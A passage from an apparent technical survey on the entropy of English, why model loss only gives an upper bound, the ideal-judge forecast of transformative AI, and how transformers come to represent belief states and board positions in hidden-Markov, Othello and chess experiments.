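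They also saved copies of their own model during training and tested each one. Performance with short contexts soon came close to its final level, while performance with long contexts improved much more slowly. The model learned long-range structure last, so part of what a current model cannot predict may be structure it has not learned yet.

How far the decline goes is unknown. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued from Shannon's data that the entropy per character falls roughly as one over the square root of the context length, which would take it to zero. The new measurements are compatible with an eventual zero, but the decline is much slower than the data from short contexts suggest. A floor of zero would mean that the new information in each character becomes negligible as a text grows very long, but it would not make the first page of a book predictable. Measurements up to 10,000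 characters also cannot rule out that the decline stops at 20,000.

### Why a loss is only a ceiling

A language model's expected loss is never below the entropy of English, so every estimate from a model is an upper bound. A better model can lower that bound. Measuring losses cannot establish a lower bound, because that would require showing that no predictor could do better, including those that nobody has built. If a file lists the digits of pi from the millionth onward, a model that treats the digits as random has a loss of 3.32 bits per digit, and its results give no sign that a lower loss is possible. A model that recognized the source and could calculate the digits would have a loss close to zero.

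A model's probabilities at each position imply an expected loss, and a perfect predictor's actual loss would match it on average. Scheibner and colleagues found close agreement between the two at long contexts for three of their four models, while Qwen3's actual loss was higher than its expected loss. They note that being close to the true distribution is only one possible reason for agreement.

A model's expected surprise can match its actual surprise even when the model predicts English poorly. A model that uses only Shannon's letter frequencies, and ignores all preceding text, has an expected surprise of 4.03 bits per letter, and its measured surprise on ordinary English is also 4.03 bits. Yet the upper bound from Shannon's guessing game puts this at least 2.7 bits above the entropy of English. The match shows that a model's confidence is right on average for the clues it uses, but the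 model may be ignoring other clues. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* makes a similar point about generated text, where a model that uses only word frequencies easily keeps its uncertainty steady.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had base models with up to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Human text stayed about equally predictable throughout, but the models' uncertainty about their own text rose increasingly far above their loss on human text. A perfect predictor's uncertainty would not drift like this, so these models are not perfect predictors.

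The size of the gap can't be inferred from the drift, because small errors can add up to a large drift over a long text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* proves a limit on the drift in terms of the gap, and *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates it for whole texts. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the limit is useless if the gap exceeds about 0.0005 nats per token.

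Cao and colleagues also found that larger models drifted hardly any less on Wikipedia and stories, and moderately less on code. The suggested reason is rare words and ideas. A model may start to drift when it generates something it saw only once in training, and the chance of this depends on how common rare items are. In text, the nth most frequent word has a probability of roughly 0.1/n, as Shannon noted in 1951, so many words remain rare however much text a model reads. In a simplified version of this theory, the chance of producing an item seen only once is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data and α measures how quickly frequencies drop with rank. For code, α was about 1.5, so a thousand times more data would cut the chance tenfold. For stories, α was about 1.1, so a tenfold cut would take about ten billion times more data.

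### Estimates by other methods

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, tried to explain the floor by the way stories divide into parts. A story has a few main sections, each section has a few smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens. They modeled this by cutting a text at random into four pieces, some possibly empty, and then cutting each piece in the same way. They chose four because it is the number of ideas that people can keep in working memory. A ten-token passage has 286 possible first cuts, so choosing one at random carries 8.2 bits. Adding up the choices at every level gives about 2.5 nats per token for a long text.

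Llama-3.3-70B had a loss of 2.56 nats per token on 925 stories from Reddit, strikingly close to the calculated entropy. But the calculation counts only the ways to divide a text, not the choice of words within each piece, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing. The model's loss is also only an upper bound on the entropy of the text. When Zhong and colleagues had language models divide real texts into pieces, the best-fitting number of pieces was three for children's stories by human authors and six for modern poetry. More pieces mean a higher entropy, so this method also gives a different minimum loss for each genre.

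Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, estimated entropy without using a model's loss, by measuring a collection of American English with contexts of up to six symbols and extending a curve to infinity. This gave 0.716 bits per word for writing and 1.255 for speech, whereas one bit per letter would imply about 5 bits for an average English word. The estimates are probably low because there was too little data. An alphabet of 45 symbols has about 8 billion six-symbol sequences, and the written part of the collection has only 11.5 million words. A context that appears only once seems to determine what follows it, which makes the entropy look far too low. For some of the AI-written text, the method gave negative entropies, which are impossible. Scharringhausen says the samples are probably too small.

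### The ideal judge

Even if someone knew the floor, a gap of 0.05 bits per token would be hard to interpret. Barnett and Besiroglu converted the gap into the amount of text a judge needs to tell a model from the people it imitates. Their ideal judge knows both the true probabilities and the model's, and starts with even odds that a human wrote the text. For each token, the judge multiplies these odds by the true probability divided by the model's. A token with a true probability of 0.2 and a model probability of 0.1 doubles the odds.

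The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the evidence in bits. On human text, its average per token is exactly the gap to the floor. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of evidence, so with a gap of 0.05 bits per token it takes an average of 6.64/0.05 ≈ 133 tokens, or about a paragraph. The method comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on deciding between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible.

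This figure is the time needed to recognize a human text as human. Recognizing the model's text depends on the reverse divergence, which the loss does not measure. The two divergences are close when the model's probabilities are all nearly right, but they can be far apart. Suppose a model gives 1% of its probability to tokens that could never come next and is otherwise correct. Its gap is about 0.0145 bits, so the judge needs about 460 tokens of human text to reach odds of 100 to 1 that a human wrote it. In the model's own text, an impossible token appears after 100 tokens on average, and that one token proves that the model wrote the text.

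### From the judge to a forecast

Barnett and Besiroglu used the ideal judge to forecast how much computation would be enough to train a "transformative" AI, one with a very large effect on the economy and society. They assumed that if an expert cannot tell a model's long outputs from those of the people it imitates, the model must be at least as competent as those people. They also assumed that a human expert collects evidence more slowly than the ideal judge by a constant factor. If that factor is 50, for example, and the expert should need a 10,000-token scientific paper to reach odds of 100 to 1, the gap between the model's loss and E can be at most 50 × 6.64/10,000 ≈ 0.033 bits per token. Hoffmann's formula then gives the computation needed to reach that loss.

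The result was extremely uncertain. The team's guesses ranged from about 10 to 290 for the slowdown factor and from about 3,000 to 140,000 tokens for the required length. Barnett and Besiroglu called the estimates speculative and noted that nobody had yet tested the method. Their first calculation gave a noticeable probability that transformative AI would need no more computation than developers had already used. No such AI had appeared, so they had to adjust the calculation.

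The forecast is very sensitive to errors in E. By the formula, a model would need infinite computation to reach the fitted constant. If the true floor is 0.05 bits per token lower, even that model would have a gap of 0.05 bits, and the ideal judge would need only 133 tokens. An error of this kind is quite plausible, because code length keeps falling as contexts get longer.

Progress since then has also come partly from post-training, which has made models better at long tasks while moving them away from the distribution of human text. Cao and colleagues found that post-training for following instructions lowers a model's uncertainty about its own text but raises its loss on human text. They use this to explain why assistants and reasoning models can write long, coherent outputs although base models drift. Barnett and Besiroglu had allowed for this by presenting their figure as an upper limit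 on the computation needed, since a program can play excellent Go without playing like a person. The forecast may well hold as an upper limit, but a model's distance from human text has turned out to be a poor guide to its abilities.

### What a small gap can hide

A fact that seldom comes up in text, like the murderer's name in Sutskever's detective novel, barely affects the average loss. Suppose the fact comes up once in every million tokens, and a model gives the right token a probability of 1% where a perfect predictor would be certain. The model's loss on that token is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, which adds only 0.0000066 bits per token to the average. But anyone who asks the model for the fact would get the right answer about one time in a hundred.

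A gap of 0.05 bits per token could contain about 7,500 failures like this. Even the ideal judge would have to read about a million tokens of human text, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 from one such failure alone.

Training gives a large model many chances to learn a fact of this frequency. In V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens, a fact needed once per million tokens would have come up about 33 million times. A fact needed once per trillion tokens would have come up about 33 times, and a model that gives it a probability of 1% instead of 100% adds less than a hundred-billionth of a bit per token to its average loss.

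## Sequences whose best predictor is known exactly

Nobody can check what a perfect predictor of English would look like inside, but researchers can check this for text they generate with a simple random process, usually a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model has a set of internal states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

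### Tracking a hidden state

Suppose the machine has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.8 at each step. State A emits 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, and state B does the reverse. Before the first symbol, both states are equally likely, so the probability of a 0 is 0.5.

Now the machine emits a 0. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, weights each state by how likely it was to emit that symbol:

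P(A | 0) = (0.5 · 0.9) / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1) = 0.9

The machine may switch states before the next symbol, which lowers the probability of A to 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74. The probability of another 0 is therefore 0.74 · 0.9 + 0.26 · 0.1 = 0.692.

The pair (0.74, 0.26) is a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The same update works for any hidden Markov model. Let η be the list of state probabilities, and let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. After the symbol x, the belief state becomes ηT(x) divided by the sum of its entries.

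| Symbols so far | Probability of state A at the next step | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.692 |
| 00 | 0.777 | 0.722 |
| 10 | 0.656 | 0.625 |

The machine's future depends on its past only through its current state, so the belief state contains everything in the earlier symbols that helps with prediction. The last two rows of the table both end in 0 but give different probabilities, so the latest symbol alone is not enough. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) restates the general result that, unless the machine has redundant states, its belief states form the unique minimal structure for perfect prediction.

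Near-perfect prediction takes much less memory. A predictor of this machine with no memory has a loss of 1 bit per symbol. Remembering the last symbol lowers the loss to 0.891 bits, and remembering the last two lowers it to 0.884. The lowest possible loss is about 0.883 bits.

### A fractal predicted in advance

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, acquire belief states when trained only to predict the next symbol. Their main machine, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. The version they used keeps its state 90% of the time and emits that state's own symbol 85% of the time.

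A belief state for Mess3 is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the belief states for all possible sequences gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The team could calculate this picture without looking at any network.

The network had four layers, represented each position with 64 numbers, and handled sequences of up to ten symbols. After training, the team recorded the last layer's 64 numbers for every possible input and fitted a linear regression, which estimated each state's probability as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The estimates reproduced the fractal closely.

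A regression that combines 64 numbers might find a pattern that the network does not contain, so the team ran controls. A regression fitted on 20% of the data did about as well on the other 80%. When the team randomly reassigned the belief states to different inputs, the estimates collapsed to the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell.

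Mess3 can't show whether a network represents more than it needs to predict the next symbol, because its belief states can be worked out from the next-symbol probabilities. So the team also used a machine that repeatedly emits two random bits, then a bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For an observer who knows where a group of three starts, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but both are needed to predict the third. Many of the machine's 36 belief states therefore share the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states well (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-symbol probabilities poorly (0.31). The network had thus kept information that it needed only for later predictions. The whole pattern appeared only when the team combined all the layers.

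A transformer can predict perfectly without this arrangement. A recurrent network carries a single internal state from one symbol to the next, so that state must hold everything relevant. A transformer can look back at the earlier symbols, and Shai and colleagues say it is much less obvious that the same requirement applies. They cite a transformer whose weights a researcher, Rick Goldstein, chose by hand. It predicts the machine with the matching bits perfectly, but no linear regression recovers the belief states from it. The experiments are therefore evidence about what training tends to produce, and no one has yet proved that a network with perfect probabilities must perform a particular computation.

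### Bayes' rule by addition

Bayes' rule updates the belief state one symbol at a time, computing each state from the one before. Attention lets each position in a transformer gather information from all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how small networks trained on Mess3 handle this mismatch.

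Attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, as if that symbol were the only evidence. Each correction shrinks by a constant factor per step of distance. For the two-state machine, the factor would be 0.6. A single 0 raises the probability of A by 0.24, so adding the corrections for two 0s would give 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.144 = 0.884, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.777. In the real networks, the activations just after attention formed a fractal that differed from the true one and, over a middle range of machine settings, closely matched the one this addition predicts. The processing after attention then transformed it into the correct shape.

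The theory also predicted that networks with one attention head, a unit that computes a single set of weights, would fail when Mess3 changes state often enough. The factor then becomes negative, so a symbol's influence should alternate in sign with distance, but attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head did perform worse on such machines, and adding another head solved the problem. This is stronger evidence than a good regression fit, because it concerns how the network computes its predictions.

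### When a short summary is enough

The number of probabilities in a belief state grows quickly with the complexity of the machine, so it matters whether a network can predict equally well from a smaller summary of the past. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, shows that a summary is good enough for predicting the next token if the true next-token probabilities can be calculated from it. If the summary merges histories with different probabilities, the best possible prediction is the average of those probabilities, and the extra loss is their average divergence from it. For the two-state machine, remembering only the last symbol merges 00 with 10, so the predictor has to use 0.692 for both. This adds 0.007 bits of loss per symbol compared with remembering the last two. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, distinguishes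 this loss from the loss that occurs when the summary contains the needed information but the network's final step uses it badly.

A predictor can track far fewer numbers when the hidden process consists of independent parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into single symbols, so the network's input did not directly show that there were five. A joint belief about all five takes 242 numbers, but five separate beliefs take only ten and lose no information, because the processes do not affect one another. The trained network's activations varied almost entirely within 11 dimensions, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135.

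The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. This noise links the beliefs about the five processes, because a symbol that is implausible for one process is probably noise and therefore weaker evidence about the other four. Ten numbers are then no longer enough for perfect prediction, but every network still came to use about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The network trained with 20% random symbols stayed close to ten, while those trained with more noise later used more dimensions. Training therefore reached a lower-dimensional approximation well before the more accurate solution, which it did not always reach.

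Another approximation that takes little computation is to use only recent symbols. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a single-layer transformer on sequences from one three-state machine. The transformer's attention was concentrated on a few recent symbols, and its output weights nearly matched the best linear formula for predicting from the last eight. This differs from updating a belief, though it can give almost the same predictions when old symbols matter little.

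### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explained it by assuming that a hidden Markov model generates each training document and that the document's hidden topic sets that model's rules. A perfect predictor of such documents has to infer the topic from the text so far.

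A prompt might give the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then stop at "Marie Curie was". Few documents look like this, but each example in the prompt still favors topics in which a nationality follows a name. If there are only two possible topics, and each example is four times as likely under one as under the other, three examples turn even odds into 64 to 1. The model's prediction is the average of the topics' predictions, weighted by each topic's probability given the prompt.

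Xie and colleagues proved that this prediction becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example supplies enough evidence to outweigh the prompt's differences from the training data. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly. In their experiments on artificial data, larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory does not explain. A rival explanation is that the network runs a form of gradient descent on the examples.

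Researchers can also test an ordinary language model directly by putting a hidden Markov model's output in its prompt. The language model then has to infer both the hidden Markov model and its current state. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for 234 settings. The open models tested came close to the accuracy of an algorithm that knew the true hidden Markov model, most reliably when that model's output was fairly predictable and its earlier states soon had little effect on later ones.

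Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, examined the activations of six open models given 20,000 symbols from each of 40 machines. Linear regressions on the activations recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the team replaced the part of the activations that corresponded to the belief state with that of a different sequence, the predictions shifted to match the new belief. Substituting a randomly chosen belief did not have this effect.

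Yet the output of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically only as accurate as a predictor that uses the last three to five symbols. Regressions trained on the activations to predict the next symbol usually did better than the models' own output, which suggests that the final layers don't use all of the available information. The researchers had chosen machines that the models predicted well, and caution that regressions can find structure that a model does not use. Dai and colleagues (2026) compared 12 open models with several known prediction methods, and none of the methods matched the models' behavior on every machine.

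*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) argues that it is not. The test uses data whose order carries no information, such as flips of a biased coin. If a Bayesian who knows that order is irrelevant gives the next flip a 60% chance of heads, the average prediction for a much later flip must also be 60%, because the flips the Bayesian imagines in between add no evidence. The researchers gave models 50 flips and had them generate more. Most models were consistent with this rule over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were common over 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly even over short continuations.

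A model that fails the test is not learning about coins as a statistician would, but it may still be following Bayes' rule. The perfect predictor of the two-state machine would fail, because after one 0 it gives another 0 a probability of 0.692 at the next step and 0.615 at the step after. A language model has trained on many kinds of sequence in which order matters, so it may not assume that the order of coin flips is irrelevant. Errors also build up over long generated sequences, as Cao and colleagues found for ordinary text, so failures on short continuations are stronger evidence than failures on long ones.

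Newer tests present evidence in words. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models' judgments correlate moderately with the correct probabilities but depend on the order of the evidence. In a simulated trial, the conviction rate fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. These tests measure a model's answers to questions, which can be wrong even if its next-token probabilities are good.

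### From small machines to real text

The small networks learned the predicted structure under very favorable conditions. The machines that generated their training data had three to five states and an alphabet of two or three symbols. There are only 59,049 different sequences of ten Mess3 symbols, and training examples could be generated as needed. The networks also came close to the lowest possible loss, and the match with the belief states improved as they approached it.

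Natural text has far more to keep track of. A full belief state over thirteen yes-or-no facts assigns a probability to each of 8,192 combinations, while Qwen3.5-9B represents each position with 4,096 numbers. If the facts are unrelated, thirteen probabilities are enough, but otherwise the network may have to drop some information about how they depend on one another. In their 2024 paper, Shai and colleagues note the same problem for chess and Othello, where the hidden state is the board position, and leave open which information a network would keep. The theory is mainly about optimal prediction, and the two-state machine shows how little of a belief state a predictor may need to come within 0.001 bits of the floor.

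Jerpelea (2026) tried an intermediate case in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, generated ordinary-looking text while a program strengthened one of eight unrelated features in its activations. The hidden state was which feature the program strengthened. At each token, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbor on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter network on about 100 million tokens of this text.

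An ideal observer that knew the rules and Gemma's probabilities could identify the active feature 76.2% of the time. A regression on the new network's activations identified it 57.7% of the time and matched the observer's belief state with an R² of 0.49. For another network, trained on text in which the feature could jump to any of the other seven, the R² on the same documents was 0.41. Most of the match therefore comes from recognizing the features in the text, and only about 0.08 of the R² comes from having learned how the hidden state changes.

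## Othello and chess models trained on lists of moves

The hidden Markov models in those experiments mostly had few states. A board game has an enormous number of positions, yet anyone who knows the rules can work out the current one exactly from the moves so far. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, therefore proposed chess as a test of whether language models keep track of the situation a text describes. They wrote each move as a starting square and a destination, so they could end an unfinished game with a starting square and check whether the piece there could reach the destination the model predicted. The models appeared to track the position, but a test of their outputs could not show how.

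### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a network that predicts moves in Othello, a game with simpler rules than chess. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the center. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs then change color, so one move can alter squares some distance away, and a disc may change color many times in a game.

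Othello-GPT is a network with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the center. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The input did not include the board, the rules, or which squares are neighbors.

If ten moves are legal, the perfect predictor of randomly played games gives each of them a probability of 10% and every other move zero. Since random play could produce any legal game, this predictor would never predict an illegal move in any of them.

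Othello-GPT came close to perfect prediction. In positions from new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games cannot explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%. Another version, trained on about 112,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) later reported that a network of the same size exceeded the lowest possible loss by about 0.5% as much as a predictor that gives every square the same probability. In a position with ten legal moves, that excess is roughly 0.013 bits.

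### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, little better than the 26.7% error on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, while on the random network their error never fell below 25%. The team concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. In the championship version, the best nonlinear probe still got 9.4% of squares wrong.

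Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. This probe was correct for up to 99.6% of squares, while one that classified discs as black or white reached only 75%.

A nonlinear probe can recover a disc's color where a linear probe fails, because the players alternate. Suppose that one number in the activations is +1 when the disc on C4 belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On Black's turns, +1 means a black disc, and on White's turns it means a white one. A linear probe multiplies the number by the same weight every time, so it can't be right about the color on both players' turns. A nonlinear probe can take into account whose turn it is. Encoding discs as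 "mine" or "yours" also suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attended only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attended only to the opponent's.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found similar board features in all of them.

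### How much of the board a guess can recover

The move list gives away much of the board, so even a 75% score is less impressive than it sounds. The list shows which squares have discs and which player placed each one, so a probe needs the network only to determine which discs have changed color since. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on these facts alone, without computing any flips. They classified 80% of squares correctly, compared with 46% by chance.

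On Garg's data, a linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the 80% baseline from classifiers that never saw the network, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. For the other probes, Garg calculated how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score they closed. A nonlinear probe for black and white scored 89%, closing (0.89 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 45% of the gap. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99% against a baseline of 81%, closing 92% of the gap.

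Garg's probes were trained on far fewer positions than the original probes, so the 45% is a lower bound. On the same scale, the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported would close about nine tenths of the gap. The check removes the weakest number from the evidence and confirms that the network computes flips.

Othello-GPT also made more errors just after a pass. A player with no legal move has to pass, but the move list does not record passes, so the network must infer from the board that the turn has changed. The move it rated most likely was legal in 99.94% of all Garg's test positions, but in only 98.67% of those just after a pass.

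### Editing the board

A probe can find information that a network never uses. To test whether Othello-GPT's predictions depend on its internal board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one square switched to a different color. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, it made 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves that it included and legal ones that it left out. Without the edit, it averaged 2.68 errors against the same altered board.

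They repeated this with 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could reach, and the network averaged 0.06 errors. It could not have seen the right moves for these boards in training, so this is particularly good evidence that it computes moves from the board.

Researchers had to edit several layers because, after a change to one layer, the next layer partly restored the original board from information that the edit had not touched. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) suggests that the network builds its board gradually and uses it while building it. If so, researchers can read the board at a single layer but may have to edit several to control the predictions.

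Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which left 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors.

Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and in another it removes trapped discs from the board. The researchers could edit a network's representation of the board in one game almost as well with probe directions from the other game as with the first game's own directions. A third variant kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the names of the squares. When the researchers gave the network ordinary Othello moves and rotated its activations at a single layer, it predicted the right moves under the scrambled names, so its representation of the board was largely independent of the tokens.

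Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended this to real chess games. He trained a model only to predict the next character of game records, and could again read and edit an internal board. The model also estimated the players' skill, since stronger players choose different moves. Adding a "skill" direction to its activations raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. This is a small but direct example of what Sutskever and janus expected, that a predictor would infer something about the people behind a text because it helps with prediction.

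### Many local rules

These experiments don't show how the network works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that the network combines many rules, each about a small part of the board. Under one rule, if someone has played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 become more likely to be "theirs". The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

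The last steps, from board to legal moves, looked similar. A move is legal if a line of the opponent's discs next to the square ends in one of the player's own, and there are 1,036 such patterns. For 75.2% of them, the team found a neuron in one of three later layers that almost perfectly detected the pattern or a small group of patterns that allow the same move. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which may help because corners, for example, are impossible in the first few moves and more likely to be legal near the end. The team's best guess was that the network is only a collection of such rules, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since automated the search for neurons that follow such rules.

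Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so simpler clues may be enough to predict them. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network was also using the board.

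Calling Othello-GPT's rules "heuristics" is a criticism only if the network could have used a better method. The obvious method, updating the board after each move, takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. Commenters on the post argued that applying many partly reliable rules in parallel may be close to the best this design allows. One pointed out that even a simple algorithm would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if a network ran all its steps at once. Similarly, the predictor in the example of the clerk's sums gets the right total without following the clerk's procedure.

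### Where the rules break

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, a stricter test than checking whether its most likely move is legal. They distinguished moves onto an occupied square, moves onto an empty square that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. The total was low early in the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. A perfect predictor would give these moves no probability, so this alone puts the network's loss at least −log₂(1 − 0.071) ≈ 0.11 bits above the lowest possible loss at that point.

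They also looked inside the network for signs that a move had broken the rules. A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves accurately, but it needs labeled examples, so they tried a detector without labels, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next. After an illegal move, these shifts tended to be smaller than usual for that stage of the game. Given one legal and one illegal move, the detector would rank the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to about 75% when the researchers first converted the activations into a sparse set of features. The scores for legal and illegal moves overlapped heavily, and the work does not show what causes the network to predict illegal moves.

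### Opponents that provoke illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched directly for failures in chess models. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves one available. This standard is strict, since a model fails it with a single counterexample. It is still weaker than a perfect match, because a sound model may ignore some legal moves.

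They trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, four on each of six collections of games. Three collections contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contained strong play from a game database, games by the chess program Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. For each collection, one model learned ordinary next-token prediction and another learned to give equal probability to every legal continuation. The other two each combined one of these objectives with training a probe to read the board.

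Each model then played Black in 1,000 games, starting from ten opening moves taken from its training data. White always played legal moves and won the test if the model chose an illegal move or declared the game over too early. The table shows the results for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games.

| How White chose among the legal moves | Games in which the model failed |
|---|---|
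| The move after which some illegal reply had the highest probability | 97.2% |
| At random | 67.3% |
| The move that made the probe's reading of the board worst | 54.1% |
| The move that the model gave the lowest probability | 51.6% |
| The move that the model gave the highest probability | 17.2% |

About half of the strongest opponent's successes were false endings, and illegal moves accounted for 44.5% of all games. Against random play, illegal moves and false endings together account for only about 26 of the 67 percentage points. Some of the remainder may come from very long games, because many models suddenly became unreliable beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data.

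None of the 24 models was sound. Training on more data helped considerably, and training on human games seemed to help too. The strongest opponent beat the next-token model trained on Lichess games only 38% to 39% of the time when the openings came from the model's training data. After 60 random opening moves, this rose to 86.4%. Human players rarely reach such positions, so the model had mostly avoided failure by staying in positions like those it was trained on. The results were similar when the models sampled their moves instead of always playing the most likely one, and for another 24 models of a different design.

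### Whether the chess models use their board

Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the board read by a probe had little causal role in most of their models. An opponent that tried to make the probe's reading wrong increased the probe's errors, but it drew illegal moves from the model less often than random play did. Only 14.4% of the illegal moves it drew were legal on the probe's board, so the model usually made these moves even though the probe's board ruled them out. Training a probe together with the model raised the probe's accuracy to nearly 100%, but the strongest opponent still won 97.6% of games.

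They also compared the change in activations that would most improve the probe's reading with the change that would most improve the next-token prediction. The two changes were almost perpendicular, so at that point in the network, improving either the reading or the prediction would hardly affect the other.

This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the edits to Othello-GPT do. The probes read only the last layer, where the network may already have turned its representation of the board into a choice of move. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the activations, whereas Karvonen did so in a similar chess model and changed its predictions. The two results could both hold if the model uses the board representation in its middle layers and the last layer contains a copy that no longer affects the output.

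### How accurate predictions and broken rules coexist

The model in the table chose a legal move in 99.86% of positions from unseen games. This is compatible with a 97.2% failure rate because the 99.86% is an average over typical positions, while the failure rate depends on the worst position that an opponent can reach.

Suppose the strongest opponent, playing White, has 30 legal moves on each turn. Its games lasted about 50 moves after the opening, or 25 turns for White, so it could examine about 750 positions in a game. If the model fails in 0.14% of positions, it would fail in about one of those 750. The opponent also steers toward positions where the model is more likely to make an illegal move. The opponent's success shows that the model is not sound, but the model could still make very few mistakes in ordinary play.

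Next-token training also does little to correct some errors about the board. If two positions allow the same moves, a network that confuses them still predicts the next random move perfectly. The confusion affects the loss only if the difference between the positions matters for later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) calls a square useless if it does not affect which moves are currently legal. Othello-GPT represents such squares partly because they help with later predictions and partly because the same computations serve several purposes. But the direct training signal favors the useful squares, so the network learns the board unevenly.

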